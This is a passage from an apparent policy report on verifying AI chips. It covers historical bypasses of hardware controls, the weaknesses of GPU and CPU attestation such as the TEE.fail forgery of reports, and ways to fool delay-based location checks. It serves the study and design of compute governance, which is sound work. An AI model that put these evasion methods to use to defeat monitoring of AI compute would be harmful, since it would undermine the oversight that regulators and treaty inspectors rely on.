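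In 1994, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories published a way to defeat the escrow system without opening the chip. He tested a prototype card that used the same system, and *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* showed that a user could get another device to accept a false escrow field after about 42 minutes on average. The two users could then communicate with the government's own strong encryption, and investigators could not recover the key. Officials reasonably replied that nobody would wait that long to make a telephone call, but the delay mattered much less for stored messages.

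Blaze's paper hurt the programme's credibility, but Clipper was already unpopular. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* attributes the programme's end to a fierce backlash from security experts and privacy advocates. Anyone who disliked the chip could also use encryption software without an escrow field, so even a flawless chip would have controlled only the people who chose to buy it.

### NVIDIA's mining limiter

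The closest commercial precedent for limits on AI chips is NVIDIA's attempt to slow one kind of computation on a general-purpose processor. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than NVIDIA could supply them to gamers. In February, the company released the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and cut mining speed by about half. A spokesman said a secure handshake between the chip, its firmware and its driver would prevent anyone from removing the limiter.

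About three weeks later, NVIDIA itself published a test driver containing code meant for internal development, which lifted the limit in some configurations. The company withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it, and cards already sold would still run it. In May NVIDIA began shipping revised cards that needed newer drivers.

By August 2021, mining software could recover about 70 per cent of full speed on the revised cards, and in May 2022 a program recovered all of it. Between those dates, the extortion group Lapsus$ broke into NVIDIA's network and demanded that the company remove the limiter. Ethereum stopped using mining in September 2022, and a driver released the following month reportedly lifted the limit.

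The limiter on the revised cards worked fully for about three months and partly for another nine, out of the 16 months in which it had a purpose. That is a respectable delay for a control on millions of consumer devices. But the program that finally removed the limit was a class break, so it cost each miner almost nothing. With a limit on AI training, customers would have far more money at stake, and the limit would likewise have to distinguish the restricted computation from everything else the chip does.

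### Television cards and games consoles

Pay-television companies had to defend their controls against their own customers for decades. Some early cards made every channel available at first, and the broadcaster sent signals to switch off those the subscriber hadn't paid for. Anderson and Kuhn report that subscribers found a very cheap way to stop the card from recording these signals, so they could cancel their subscriptions and keep watching.

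Better cards made attacks more expensive, though less than their makers expected. Some pirates used ion-beam machines, which cost several million dollars, but they could rent time on one instead of buying it. Kuhn defeated a processor made by Dallas Semiconductor that a European signals agency had described as the most secure on general sale. The work took under three months in a student laboratory, with about $300 of special equipment and an ordinary computer, and yielded all the secrets of some pay-television systems. Manufacturers also left protections unused. One family of smart cards had a sensor for abnormal clock speeds, but the sensor caused so many false alarms that the card's operating system stopped using it.

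Broadcasters stayed in business because they could change the signal and send out new cards. In January 2001, a week before the Super Bowl, the American satellite company DirecTV transmitted a signal that disabled a reported 100,000 pirate cards. As later cards became harder to copy, many pirates bought one valid subscription and shared the channel keys over the internet, so broadcasters kept losing customers even though the cards worked as designed.

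Console makers lock their machines to approved software, partly because they earn much of their money from games. Jailbreaking, or breaking this lock, lets owners run other programs and sometimes pirated games. The lock on the first Nintendo Switch, released in March 2017, held for about a year. Hackers ran the Linux operating system on the console in February 2018, and in April Warren's *Nintendo’s Switch can be hacked to run custom apps and games* reported that a flaw in its NVIDIA chip had been published. The flaw was in start-up code permanently written into the chip, so Nintendo could not repair the consoles it had sold. Comptoir Hardware's *Pour jailbreaker la Switch 2, il a sorti Codex* (2026) explains that Nintendo could only correct the chip in new consoles, which owners then had to open and fit with an extra part to jailbreak.

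The PlayStation 3's software-signing protection held for about four years. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that a mistake in how Sony produced its digital signatures let outsiders calculate the secret key. Anyone with that key could sign software that existing consoles would accept as Sony's. Earlier that year Sony had removed the option to install Linux, which gave skilled hobbyists a new reason to attack the console.

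Microsoft's Xbox One, released in November 2013, is the most durable of these consoles. Its start-up code resisted public attack for about 12 years, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Breaking The “Unhackable” Xbox One*. The 2026 RE//verse conference abstract *Hacking the Xbox One* describes separate protections for each layer of software, with keys that change between versions, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run the next. The small start-up program was the only critical code outside this scheme, because Microsoft had no way to replace it.

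Markus Gaasedelen broke that program in 2026. He needed physical access, custom measuring equipment and automated runs of up to millions of restarts to find settings that worked. With the right settings, the attack succeeds about once in 10,000 tries. If an owner could make one try per second, a success would take nearly three hours on average. Microsoft cannot repair the affected consoles, but KitGuru reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, whose successor had been on sale for more than five years by 2026. The program held until 2026 partly because demand for a break was weak. Since 2016 Microsoft had let owners run their own programs in an official developer mode, and many Xbox games were also available for ordinary computers.

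Sony is still patching security flaws in the PlayStation 5. Engadget's *The latest PlayStation firmware may have already been cracked* (2026) reports that a jailbreak called Relapse allowed pirated games to run on older system software until an October update closed the flaw. Later that month, a developer appeared to have broken into the updated version, but running pirated games would require a further break in a deeper layer. Sony also required the update for its online service and some new games, according to Multiplayer.it's *Il jailbreak di PS5 si diffonde, Sony corre ai ripari*. By the beginning of December, Sony had released four updates in six weeks, and the known jailbreaks reportedly worked only on older versions, according to VGC's *Sony updates PS5 firmware for the fourth time in six weeks*.

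AI has made some of this work faster. In October 2026 the researcher Sammy Hajhamid published a partial jailbreak of the Switch 2 after about two weeks' work with Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. Codex found a flaw in a $25 programming app that Nintendo sold in its online shop, according to Infobae's *Un hacker desbloqueó la Nintendo Switch 2 por primera vez* (2026). Codex's first attempt, through the console's web browser, had failed. According to *Researcher Claims To Have Successfully Jailbroken Nintendo Switch 2*, the jailbreak needs a connected computer and stops working at every restart. It doesn't run copied commercial games. The app soon disappeared from the shop, but copies already installed still work.

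### Locks on nuclear weapons

Permissive action links are coded locks that prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. They have the best public record of any embedded control. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered that the American nuclear weapons stationed in allied countries, about 7,000 according to Anderson and Kuhn, be brought under firm control or removed. Officials worried that a local commander might use one without permission, or that an ally might seize some in a crisis.

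Anderson and Kuhn found no useful public information about the detailed design of the modern locks, but the general approach is known. Designers bury the lock deep inside a large and complicated weapon. If a thief tries to reach it, other mechanisms damage essential parts and leave the weapon unusable. The designers assume that a hostile government would sacrifice several stolen bombs, and some of its technicians, to get one that worked. They therefore give priority to destroying the code, which might otherwise open other weapons in the same batch.

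Anderson and Kuhn recount a test of a device that held codes aboard airborne command posts and was meant to destroy itself in an emergency. In the test, chip fragments a millimetre across survived, so engineers rewrote the software to split each key into two parts and store them more than a millimetre apart. Rival laboratories also try to break into new designs before the military relies on them.

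Even so, the military doesn't rely on the locks alone. It keeps small, simple weapons in containers that detect tampering, because designers don't think a lock inside such a weapon could keep out a capable thief. Armed forces guard the weapons and the devices that hold the codes, and inspectors arrive without notice. A thief would have to defeat the lock while those forces were looking for the weapon, so the lock only has to delay the thief long enough to help the search. A control on an exported AI chip may have to hold for years while nobody is trying to recover the chip.

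The locks have rarely come close to a real test. During the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016, the authorities cut outside power to Incirlik air base, where the United States is believed to keep about 50 nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. American forces still controlled the vaults, so nobody had a chance to try the locks.

The organisation that holds the codes can also weaken a lock. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had for years set a launch code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. The code protected the launch system rather than the warhead, but if Blair was right, the Air Force had made its own control useless without changing the hardware.

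### Does everything get broken?

These cases are too poor a sample to show that every embedded control eventually fails. Thousands of hobbyists own the same console, and the first to break it gains a reputation by publishing the result. Far fewer people can get hold of a bank's key-storage module, and those who can usually have little to gain from publicity. A control that nobody attacks, or that withstands every attack, is rarely reported, so counting famous failures overstates how often controls fail.

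Secret bypasses bias the record the other way. Jacobs, in *Hacker unveils exploit that cracks the "unbreakable" Xbox One*, calls Gaasedelen's attack the first "public, reproducible" breach of the console's hardware defences, which leaves open whether someone did it earlier in private. Console hackers have good reasons to keep quiet, since publishing a flaw can prompt the manufacturer to fix it. The developer who appeared to have broken the PlayStation 5 update withheld the method, and he thought Hajhamid had revealed the Switch 2 flaw too soon. Sony also pays for silence, and gave another hacker $50,000 for reporting a flaw.

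Companies and states can keep a bypass secret for longer. When the broadcaster EchoStar sued NDS, a rival supplier of television cards, NDS acknowledged that its laboratory had reverse-engineered EchoStar's cards but denied helping pirates. The public might never have learned of the work without the lawsuit. A state that had defeated a treaty sensor would have even less reason to reveal it. The durations in the table are therefore upper limits on how long each control held, and controls that interest intelligence agencies may have held for much less time.

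A clean record is also weak evidence unless capable people have tried to break the control. If ten comparable teams attacked a device independently and all failed, the result would still be compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, with a chance of success as high as 26 per cent for the next team. In the case of the nuclear locks, perhaps no one has ever stolen a weapon and seriously tried to defeat its lock. The tests by rival laboratories are better evidence, but their results are secret.

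The cases do support the narrower claim that where many owners had a device to themselves and a strong reason to unlock it, someone usually achieved at least a partial bypass within about four years. The Xbox One is the main exception. People with access to secret evidence seem to hold a similar view. A senior official at a military agency told Anderson and Kuhn that designers cannot keep a chip's contents from a capable, motivated opponent and can at most impose cost and delay.

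Delay can still be enough. Four years would cover the expected service life of an AI chip, though not that of a treaty sensor.

### Why some controls lasted longer

The damage from a break depends heavily on how many devices share a key. The PlayStation 3's security failed on every console at once because Sony's signing key worked for all of them. Unique keys prevent this only if each one is expensive to extract. Each Dallas processor had its own key, but Kuhn's attack was cheap enough to repeat on one chip after another. Some systems can't easily use unique keys. The early nuclear locks shared codes within small batches, as a compromise between giving every weapon its own code and using a single code that would let a technician who learned it unlock the whole arsenal.

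Sony has used updates to keep responding to attacks on the PlayStation 5, while the early Switch consoles stayed broken because their flaw was in permanent code. But an update can also remove a control by mistake, as NVIDIA's driver did, and the maker can't undo the mistake if the faulty version still runs. The Xbox One's changing keys solved much of this problem but didn't protect the start-up code, so chip designers should keep the permanent code very small and test it thoroughly before manufacture.

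Owners can refuse an unwanted update unless they would lose something by refusing. Sony can block devices running old software from its online service, and a pay-television card is useless without the broadcaster's signal. Nintendo went further in 2025 by moving to disable tampered consoles remotely, which Fortune (2025) describes as a new approach. Suppliers have less leverage over equipment that works without a connection to them. A Russian factory can run a smuggled machine tool offline, and the dealer in the undercover investigation offered to send repair requests through the foreign company listed as the machine's buyer.

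Small numbers discourage commercial attackers, but not a state that needs only one working weapon or one silent sensor. So the nuclear designers put much of their effort into ensuring that a thief could not sacrifice a few weapons to unlock another.

Physical custody probably matters most. Anderson and Kuhn say the critical question for any tamper-resistant device is whether an attacker can get unsupervised access to it. Their example is a security module that banks used to protect customers' PINs. A service engineer could disable its alarm on one visit and take the cryptographic keys on the next. Banks accepted this weakness because they kept the module in a watched computer room and controlled the engineer's visits, but the module would have been a poor choice for a customer's home.

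These advantages tend to occur together, so we can't tell from these cases how much each contributes. The nuclear locks are guarded, few in number and extensively tested, and they might have failed without the guards even if nothing else had changed. An AI chip exported to a private data centre has no such protection, so consoles and machine tools are a better guide to how long its controls would last.

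## Can today's AI chips prove what they are and what they are running?

NVIDIA has built attestation into its data-centre chips since the H100, so an inspector could use it without waiting for new hardware. An H100 can give good evidence that it is a genuine NVIDIA chip with approved firmware. Evidence about the program it is running depends on the server's main processor, and in 2025 researchers showed that an owner can forge that evidence with less than $1,000 of equipment.

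### From the fused key to the signed report

NVIDIA has not published a full specification of the process. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced it together for the H100 from open-source drivers, patents and intercepted messages. NVIDIA fuses a unique secret key into each chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key. During secure boot, the chip takes measurements, which are short digital fingerprints that change if even one bit of what they cover changes. The chip combines its secret key with some of these measurements to make a second key, which it uses to sign its reports.

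The verifier, a program that checks the evidence, first collects a chain of five certificates, from NVIDIA's root certificate to the certificate for the report-signing key. Each certificate authenticates the next. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, since a dishonest host could supply a false one, and checks with an NVIDIA service whether NVIDIA has revoked any of the others. The chip then sends a signed report containing 64 measurement records, which the verifier compares with NVIDIA's published reference values.

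Passing the check shows that NVIDIA made the chip and that it started in an approved configuration. The measurements cover firmware and settings, not the customer's program. A chip training a forbidden model could therefore return the same measurements as a chip answering customers' questions.

### Why the GPU depends on the host processor

An AI chip of this kind, also called a GPU, relies on the server's main processor, or CPU, to load the program and data and send it work. Intel and AMD both sell CPUs with a trusted execution environment large enough to hold a whole virtual machine, the simulated computer that a cloud customer rents. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

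NVIDIA's confidential computing mode encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPU and blocks the rest of the server from the GPU's protected memory. It works only with a protected virtual machine on the CPU, which holds the code and data before the GPU receives them and has full authority to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that anyone who compromises the virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection.

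The CPU therefore has to produce a report of its own. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes how this works on AMD's chips. A small security processor inside the CPU measures the virtual machine's memory page by page as it loads, and changing one byte or the loading order changes the final measurement. The verifier sends a random number, which the virtual machine includes in its request for a report, so the host can't reuse an old one. The security processor signs the report with a key derived from the firmware version and a secret fused into the chip. The verifier checks AMD's certificates, its revocation list and the signature, then compares the measurement with the expected value.

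The host and inspector would have to agree on the exact program in advance and be able to build identical copies of it to know what measurement to expect. Even then, the measurement only identifies what the virtual machine contained at launch. It doesn't cover files loaded later from a disk, so an approved training program could still load forbidden data unless the program itself checked. Asad and colleagues add that attestation cannot show that the code has no flaws or that nobody has compromised it since it started.

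The same division applies to NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that on a server with eight B200 GPUs, a verifier needs both an Intel report on the virtual machine and an NVIDIA report on the GPU. In the paper's tests, the protection slowed well-configured AI services by about 1 to 3 per cent and training by 10 to 13 per cent. At that rate, a host training on 10,000 chips would lose the work of 1,000 to 1,300 of them. The tests covered a single server and did not examine security. On the related B300, according to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the host's own software still manages the switches that link the GPUs, though a customer can check whether the links appear healthy.

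### A dishonest administrator, or an owner with a workbench

Intel and AMD, like NVIDIA, designed these features to protect cloud customers from administrators and from each other. In AMD's design, for example, the assumed attacker controls the hypervisor, the software that runs all the virtual machines on a server, and can pause a customer's machine or try to tamper with its memory. But the assumed attacker doesn't take the running server apart. In most clouds one company both operates the hypervisor and owns the building, and Asad and colleagues point out that the design treats that company as untrusted when it operates the hypervisor but trusted as the building's owner.

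An inspector has to worry about physical attacks, since the owner can open and alter the server. Tools intended to prove facts about AI models still rely on the cloud-computing assumption that such attacks are out of scope. *PAL*M* (2026) describes a system that uses Intel TDX and the H100 to attest to properties of large models, but its threat model excludes physical attacks, including swapping one GPU for another.

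Several research teams have shown how much this assumption matters:

- In 2025 KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues at the University of Birmingham had extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers using a device that cost less than €50 and left no trace.
- An attack called WireTap, disclosed the same year, obtained a key for forging reports from older Intel servers in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of equipment, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*.
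- Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extracted such a key from newer, fully updated Intel servers for a similar sum, and obtained secrets from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD server.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, forged reports from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors using software alone.

### What TEE.fail means for NVIDIA's reports

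Earlier researchers had estimated that equipment like TEE.fail's would cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues built theirs for less than $1,000. They used the extracted Intel key to sign reports for virtual machines that had no protection. They could also present an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own. In a test on software from Phala Network, they ran AI applications outside any trusted execution environment while passing NVIDIA's attestation.

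The attack did not require extracting a key from an NVIDIA chip. The GPU's report was authentic, but the link between that GPU and the program supposedly using it was false. Suppose a host has promised to run only an approved program on a server with eight GPUs. The inspector receives eight genuine GPU reports and a forged CPU report naming the approved program. The inspector can still conclude that the eight GPUs exist and have approved firmware, but the host can run any program on them.

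If the inspector keeps a list of processors and expects a different key from each server, an attacker has to repeat TEE.fail on every server. This adds little protection because each extraction is quick. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the time as about 15 minutes, and another account puts it at three. A cluster of 10,000 GPUs has about 1,250 servers if each holds eight. At 15 minutes each, one technician would need 313 hours, or about eight working weeks. The work would probably take longer in a working data centre than in a laboratory, because someone has to take each server out of service and put it back. But even if each technician handled only one server per day, five could finish in a year.

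In the break-even formula, the cost per chip would be only $100 (a day of a technician's time at $800, spread over eight GPUs), compared with the $10,000 value of a bypassed chip in the earlier example. If the inspector didn't track individual processors, the attack would be even cheaper, since one stolen key can sign reports for any number of machines.

### "Out of scope"

In October 2025, Intel responded to TEE.fail with a security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), confirming that physical attacks of this type remain outside the scope of its chips' protections. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), published the same month, gave the same reason for planning no mitigations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the memory encryption in its current processors with an update, so the weakness will last as long as the hardware.

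AMD couldn't rely on the same exclusion for Shen and Qin's attack, which needs no physical tampering. The company published a security brief on the first stage. For the second stage, which recovers the chip's root secret, it replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because an attacker would first have to exploit a flaw that AMD had already disclosed. That flaw, like the one in the early Nintendo Switch, is in permanent start-up code. Shen and Qin had shown that reports forged through the attack can list any firmware version, so a report of up-to-date firmware from one of these chips is weak evidence.

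Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for most cloud customers. A large cloud company's data centre has armed guards, biometric locks and cameras. A physical attack there would involve several people, any of whom might report it, and the company could lose far more business than it gained from one customer's data. Administrators, however, can reach thousands of servers remotely, and the trusted execution environment makes it harder for them to spy.

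The security expert Schneier (2025) argues in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that physical access is exactly the threat these environments are supposed to protect against. The makers do exclude physical attacks in their documentation, but he has a point about how people use the technology. Some blockchain networks accept any computer that presents a valid attestation, wherever it is and whoever owns it. The computers' owners may profit from cheating, which makes these networks a closer precedent for arms control than an ordinary cloud.

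The exclusion of physical attacks is decisive for arms control because the host could carry one out itself. It owns the building and employs the guards, so the security that makes a physical attack unlikely in a commercial cloud would help hide one from an inspector. Nobody inside has to worry about losing customers, and a government may order its staff to cooperate.

Under a treaty, the chip maker's own government could also interfere. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American, so Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would have to trust that none of them had certified a false key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the CPUs they sell, and that the US government could demand them. The post concedes that this is speculation, but a rival state could not rule it out.

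### Can the gap be closed?

Some of the proposed remedies work on existing hardware, but none has publicly withstood an owner who is free to tamper with the server.

| Remedy | New silicon needed? | Tested against a hostile owner? |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking stolen keys | No | No |
| Software fixes by Intel and AMD | No | Yes, and a later attack got past them |
| Stronger memory encryption | Yes | Not at server scale |
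| Trust anchor on the AI chip | Probably | No |
| Proof of Cloud | No | Only against hostile software |

Revocation depends on someone discovering the theft. If an outsider steals a key and publishes it, the maker can revoke the certificate and honest verifiers will stop accepting it. A host that extracts a key from its own server has good reason to hide it, and the servers in the TEE.fail experiments still had Intel's highest trust rating. Intel could withdraw trust from the whole generation of processors, but this would also disqualify every honest owner. A newer Intel scheme lets an owner reset a server's identity, which invalidates endorsements of the old one. This helps an honest owner recover from a theft, but it doesn't stop a dishonest owner from extracting the new key.

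Software fixes have a poor record so far. After KU Leuven's team published an earlier attack, BadRAM, in 2024, Intel and AMD changed their software to block it. The €50 device defeated the updated protections the following year.

Stronger memory encryption would address the weakness more directly. Intel used stronger encryption in its earlier PC processors, which protected at most 512 megabytes of memory, but weakened it to protect up to a terabyte on servers. Chuang and colleagues think that combining the stronger encryption with the larger capacity will take further research. New processors would not protect servers already in use, and they would block only one type of attack. Shen and Qin cite earlier work in which researchers extracted keys from several generations of AMD processors by disturbing their power supply.

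Moving the trust anchor onto the AI chip looks more promising. The chip itself would measure the program it was about to run and sign the result, so a forged CPU report would no longer matter. A GPU's memory is also harder to reach than a server's because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor. Gu and colleagues consider an attack through the package difficult and likely to destroy the chip. This would make every extraction more expensive, as an owner might have to sacrifice valuable chips to get one key.

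But NVIDIA's current design can't work without the CPU's protected virtual machine. Graviton, a 2018 research proposal to build a trusted execution environment into the GPU itself, required changes to the GPU's command processor, and its designers could test it only in emulation. Gu and colleagues excluded physical attacks on the GPU package from their study, so their judgement about how difficult those attacks are is untested. Because the design is secret, they also couldn't establish for certain which of the H100's internal processors produces its attestation reports. They found 1,042 locations in the chip's control area that are readable in confidential mode, and there is no public explanation of what most of them do. A treaty partner worried about a hidden switch would want better answers to these questions before relying on this chip alone.

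### Proof of Cloud

Proof of Cloud assumes that servers cannot protect themselves against their owners. It adds evidence that the machine producing a report belongs to a known data-centre operator, whom the verifier trusts not to tamper with it. Interest grew after TEE.fail, when operators of some blockchain services began to require this evidence or accept only processors on an approved list.

In Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsement, the data-centre operator signs a statement that a processor with a particular identity belongs to its inventory, and the verifier checks that the processor's report contains the same identity. Google has a simpler service for its own cloud. According to Flashbots, which develops software for the Ethereum blockchain, anyone can look up a processor's identity in a public Google registry to learn whether Google owns it. The Proof of Cloud Alliance maintains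 a database covering cloud hardware more generally.

*Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) presents a more demanding design, which requires a second signed report from a separate security chip in the server. The data-centre operator issues that chip's certificate. The two reports contain overlapping measurements, and the design ties their keys together so that a host cannot pair a report from a Google server with a virtual machine running elsewhere. The researchers built a prototype on Google servers and proved mathematically that the design resists a host who controls all the software outside the protected virtual machine, assuming the operator makes no physical attack.

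That assumption is hard to drop. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) warns that an operator working with an attacker could remove an endorsed server from the building, and the server would keep passing until its endorsement expired or the operator corrected the inventory. A delay-based location check might reveal that the server had moved to another country, but probably not to a workshop across the street.

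Under a treaty, the operator is usually the host or a company the host can command, so its signature adds little. The signature of a shell company that buys chips in Malaysia to smuggle them into China adds little too. An American cloud company with its own data centre in Malaysia can give a more useful signature, because it can vouch for its servers and has a business to lose. A treaty could get a similar benefit by having a neutral party guard the building that holds the servers, or by fitting enclosures that the host cannot open unnoticed. Inspectors could also issue month-long endorsements themselves and renew them only after counting the servers on site.

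## Can a chip's location be checked when its owner wants to hide it?

A timed exchange of messages can prove that a chip's secret key is within a certain distance of a trusted server. The owner can't make the key seem closer than it is by rerouting traffic or giving a false address, because no signal travels faster than light. But the exchange locates the chip only if the key is still inside it. Nobody has published a test in which the owner of an AI chip tried to fool such a check.

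### Why satellite positioning is unsuitable

A chip could in principle work out its position from satellite signals, as a phone does, and report it. The signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) explains, so the building would need an antenna outside. The owner would control that antenna and its cable.

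Civilian GPS signals are also unencrypted and easy to imitate. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites researchers who faked them for about $200. It also describes a University of Texas team that steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong. Positioning from nearby mobile masts or Wi-Fi networks is no safer, and one researcher fooled such a system for less than $120.

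Europe's Galileo satellites now digitally sign some of their signals. A later plan for implementing chip location verification, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests using these signed signals as a supplement near borders. The signature prevents an owner from inventing a signal, but the owner could still receive a real one in Malaysia and relay it to a chip in Shenzhen, which would then calculate the position of the Malaysian antenna. Only an accurate clock outside the owner's control would reveal the delay this relay adds.

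### Timing a signed reply

Delay-based location verification leaves the measuring to the inspector:

1. The inspector sets up trusted servers, often called landmarks, at known places. One might be a rented machine in a data centre in Kuala Lumpur.
2. The server sends the chip a long random number and records the time.
3. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result.
4. The server records when the reply arrives and checks the signature against the public key on file for that chip.
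5. The server repeats the exchange, typically about 20 times, and keeps the fastest result.

The server must send a new random number each time so that the owner can't store old answers on a computer near the server. The server times the reply with its own clock, so the owner gains nothing by tampering with the chip's clock. The server keeps the fastest reply because congestion can only slow a message.

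A chip could instead work out its own location by timing its messages to well-known servers. However, Scott Best of the chip-security company Rambus points out in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that an owner can set up machines inside a private data centre that pose as Google's servers, and the chip will calculate that it is close to Google. To prevent this, the servers would have to authenticate themselves to the chip.

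Most AI chips can't run the exchange alone, because the server's CPU handles their network traffic. The later *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore requires the AI chip to sign the messages and the CPU to pass them on without being able to sign any itself. Researchers have extracted signing keys from server CPUs with less than $1,000 of equipment, and a location check that accepted the CPU's signature would be open to the same attack.

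### From a reply time to a distance

Let t be the time between sending the challenge and receiving the reply, v the fastest speed at which a signal can travel, and d the distance from the server to whoever signed. The challenge and the reply each travel at least d, so together they need at least 2d / v. Computing the signature takes some time as well, and the network adds delays of its own. So t is at least 2d / v, which gives

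d ≤ v × t / 2.

Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur receives a valid reply after 10 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the signer is at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 kilometres away. This rules out every Chinese city, including Shenzhen, which is about 2,500 kilometres away. But Singapore, Jakarta and Bangkok are all within range, so the reply does not prove that the chip is still in Malaysia. The inspector can narrow the area by combining several servers, since the signer must be within range of each one.

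Light travels through glass fibre at only about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the inspector could be sure the signal had gone by fibre, the same reply would put the signer within 1,000 kilometres. But an owner can use other routes. Radio waves travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum, and some trading firms send orders between cities by microwave because it is faster than fibre. IAPS also mentions laser links via satellite, although converting a signal from fibre to laser and back adds delay.

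| Reply time | Limit at vacuum speed | Limit at fibre speed | Does it exclude Shenzhen? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 300 km | 200 km | Yes |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | Only if the signal went by fibre |
| 30 ms | 4,500 km | 3,000 km | No |

Assuming that signals travel at the speed of light in a vacuum is safer than assuming fibre speed, but it makes honest owners fail more often. In an example from IAPS, a chip in Tokyo answers a server in Osaka, and the message takes 4.665 milliseconds each way. At fibre speed, the chip must be within 933 kilometres of Osaka, which rules out China. At vacuum speed, the limit is about 1,400 kilometres, so the test can't rule out Shanghai. Based on some experiments with real network timings, IAPS expected honest chips to fail the stricter test often, perhaps more than half the time.

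More servers would solve much of this problem. A server in Tokyo would get a faster reply from the Tokyo chip, allowing a stricter time limit that would easily exclude China. This is much harder near a border. *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location* calculates that a server in Seoul, 38 kilometres from North Korea, would need a reply within 0.25 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border. Microsoft's two South Korean data-centre regions, in Seoul and Busan, were 10 milliseconds apart in 2024. Malaysia is easier because it is so far from China.

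### Delay can be added but not removed

A fast reply is strong evidence that the key is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence of where it is. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, call this one-sided evidence, because a dishonest host can lengthen the round trip but can't shorten it below the physical minimum. Networks can also be very slow without any tampering. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 milliseconds, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far from Seoul. With a round trip of 356 milliseconds, the formula can't rule out any location on Earth.

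If the inspector treats a slow reply as a failed check, the owner gains nothing by adding delay. Many commercial systems for locating computers instead estimate the most likely position from the usual relationship between delay and distance, and an owner can distort both.

IAPS cites a 2010 study by Gill and colleagues in which added delays shifted a computer's estimated position by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping detection. Speeding up a slow connection can be just as effective. Seoul and Busan are about 325 kilometres apart, so an inspector who calibrated a system on the 10-millisecond round trip between them would read 25 milliseconds as roughly 800 kilometres. A direct fibre line could carry a message from Kuala Lumpur to Shenzhen and back in 25 milliseconds, so the system would greatly underestimate the distance between those cities.

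IAPS estimates very roughly that leasing one strand of unused fibre costs $100 to $1,500 per mile per month. At those rates, a line to Shenzhen would cost $155,000 to $2.3 million a month, or $16 to $230 per chip each month for a cluster of 10,000. A large smuggling operation could afford this, but the line would be useless against a fixed limit of 10 milliseconds.

The inspector also has to protect the servers. If an owner takes control of one, they can make it report any reply time, and IAPS cites research in which corrupting a third of the servers moved the estimated position by about 700 kilometres. Servers in Malaysia can help an export agency show that chips haven't gone to China, but a treaty inspector checking that declared chips were still in Shenzhen would need a server nearby, probably on Chinese territory, where the host government could tamper with it.

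Even with honest servers, the inspector has to decide how much variation in reply times to tolerate. Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues (2026), in *5G CATS*, simulated an owner who moves a chip to another country and sends its traffic back by fibre to an approved site. Each extra millisecond the inspector allows for slow but honest replies lets the owner hide about 100 kilometres of fibre. On an ordinary 5G mobile network, honest replies took 27 to 57 milliseconds. With a limit loose enough to accept 99.9 per cent of them, the system rejected only 0.4 per cent of replies sent through 1,000 kilometres of fibre.

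A faster type of 5G connection reduced the variation to 2.6 milliseconds, and the system then rejected every reply that had passed through 300 kilometres of fibre or more. This design would put a 5G radio inside the AI chip's package, so it needs new hardware. The simulations covered only one chip at a time on an otherwise empty network, and Rajaraman and colleagues assumed the owner couldn't tamper with the package.

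### When the key leaves the chip

The distance limit applies to whatever device holds the key. If someone copied the key to a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, that computer would pass every check while the chip worked in Shenzhen. Adding servers or tightening the time limit wouldn't help, because the computer really would be in Kuala Lumpur.

IAPS assumed that chips could keep their keys secret and left most questions about how they would do this to future research. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told AI Frontiers that NVIDIA's key is on the chip and is very small and difficult to remove. Extracting it would take highly specialised tools. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) think that an owner with ion beams or laser microscopes might be able to extract the key.

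Unlike other key thieves, a smuggler who needs the key in Malaysia and a working chip in Shenzhen can't use a method that destroys the chip, however cheap it is. They would have to extract the key from each chip without damaging it, unless dismantling a few samples revealed a flaw that could be exploited in all of them. The inspector should also keep a list of every exported chip's public key. Someone who stole the manufacturer's certifying key could certify keys for chips that don't exist, but those keys wouldn't be on the list.

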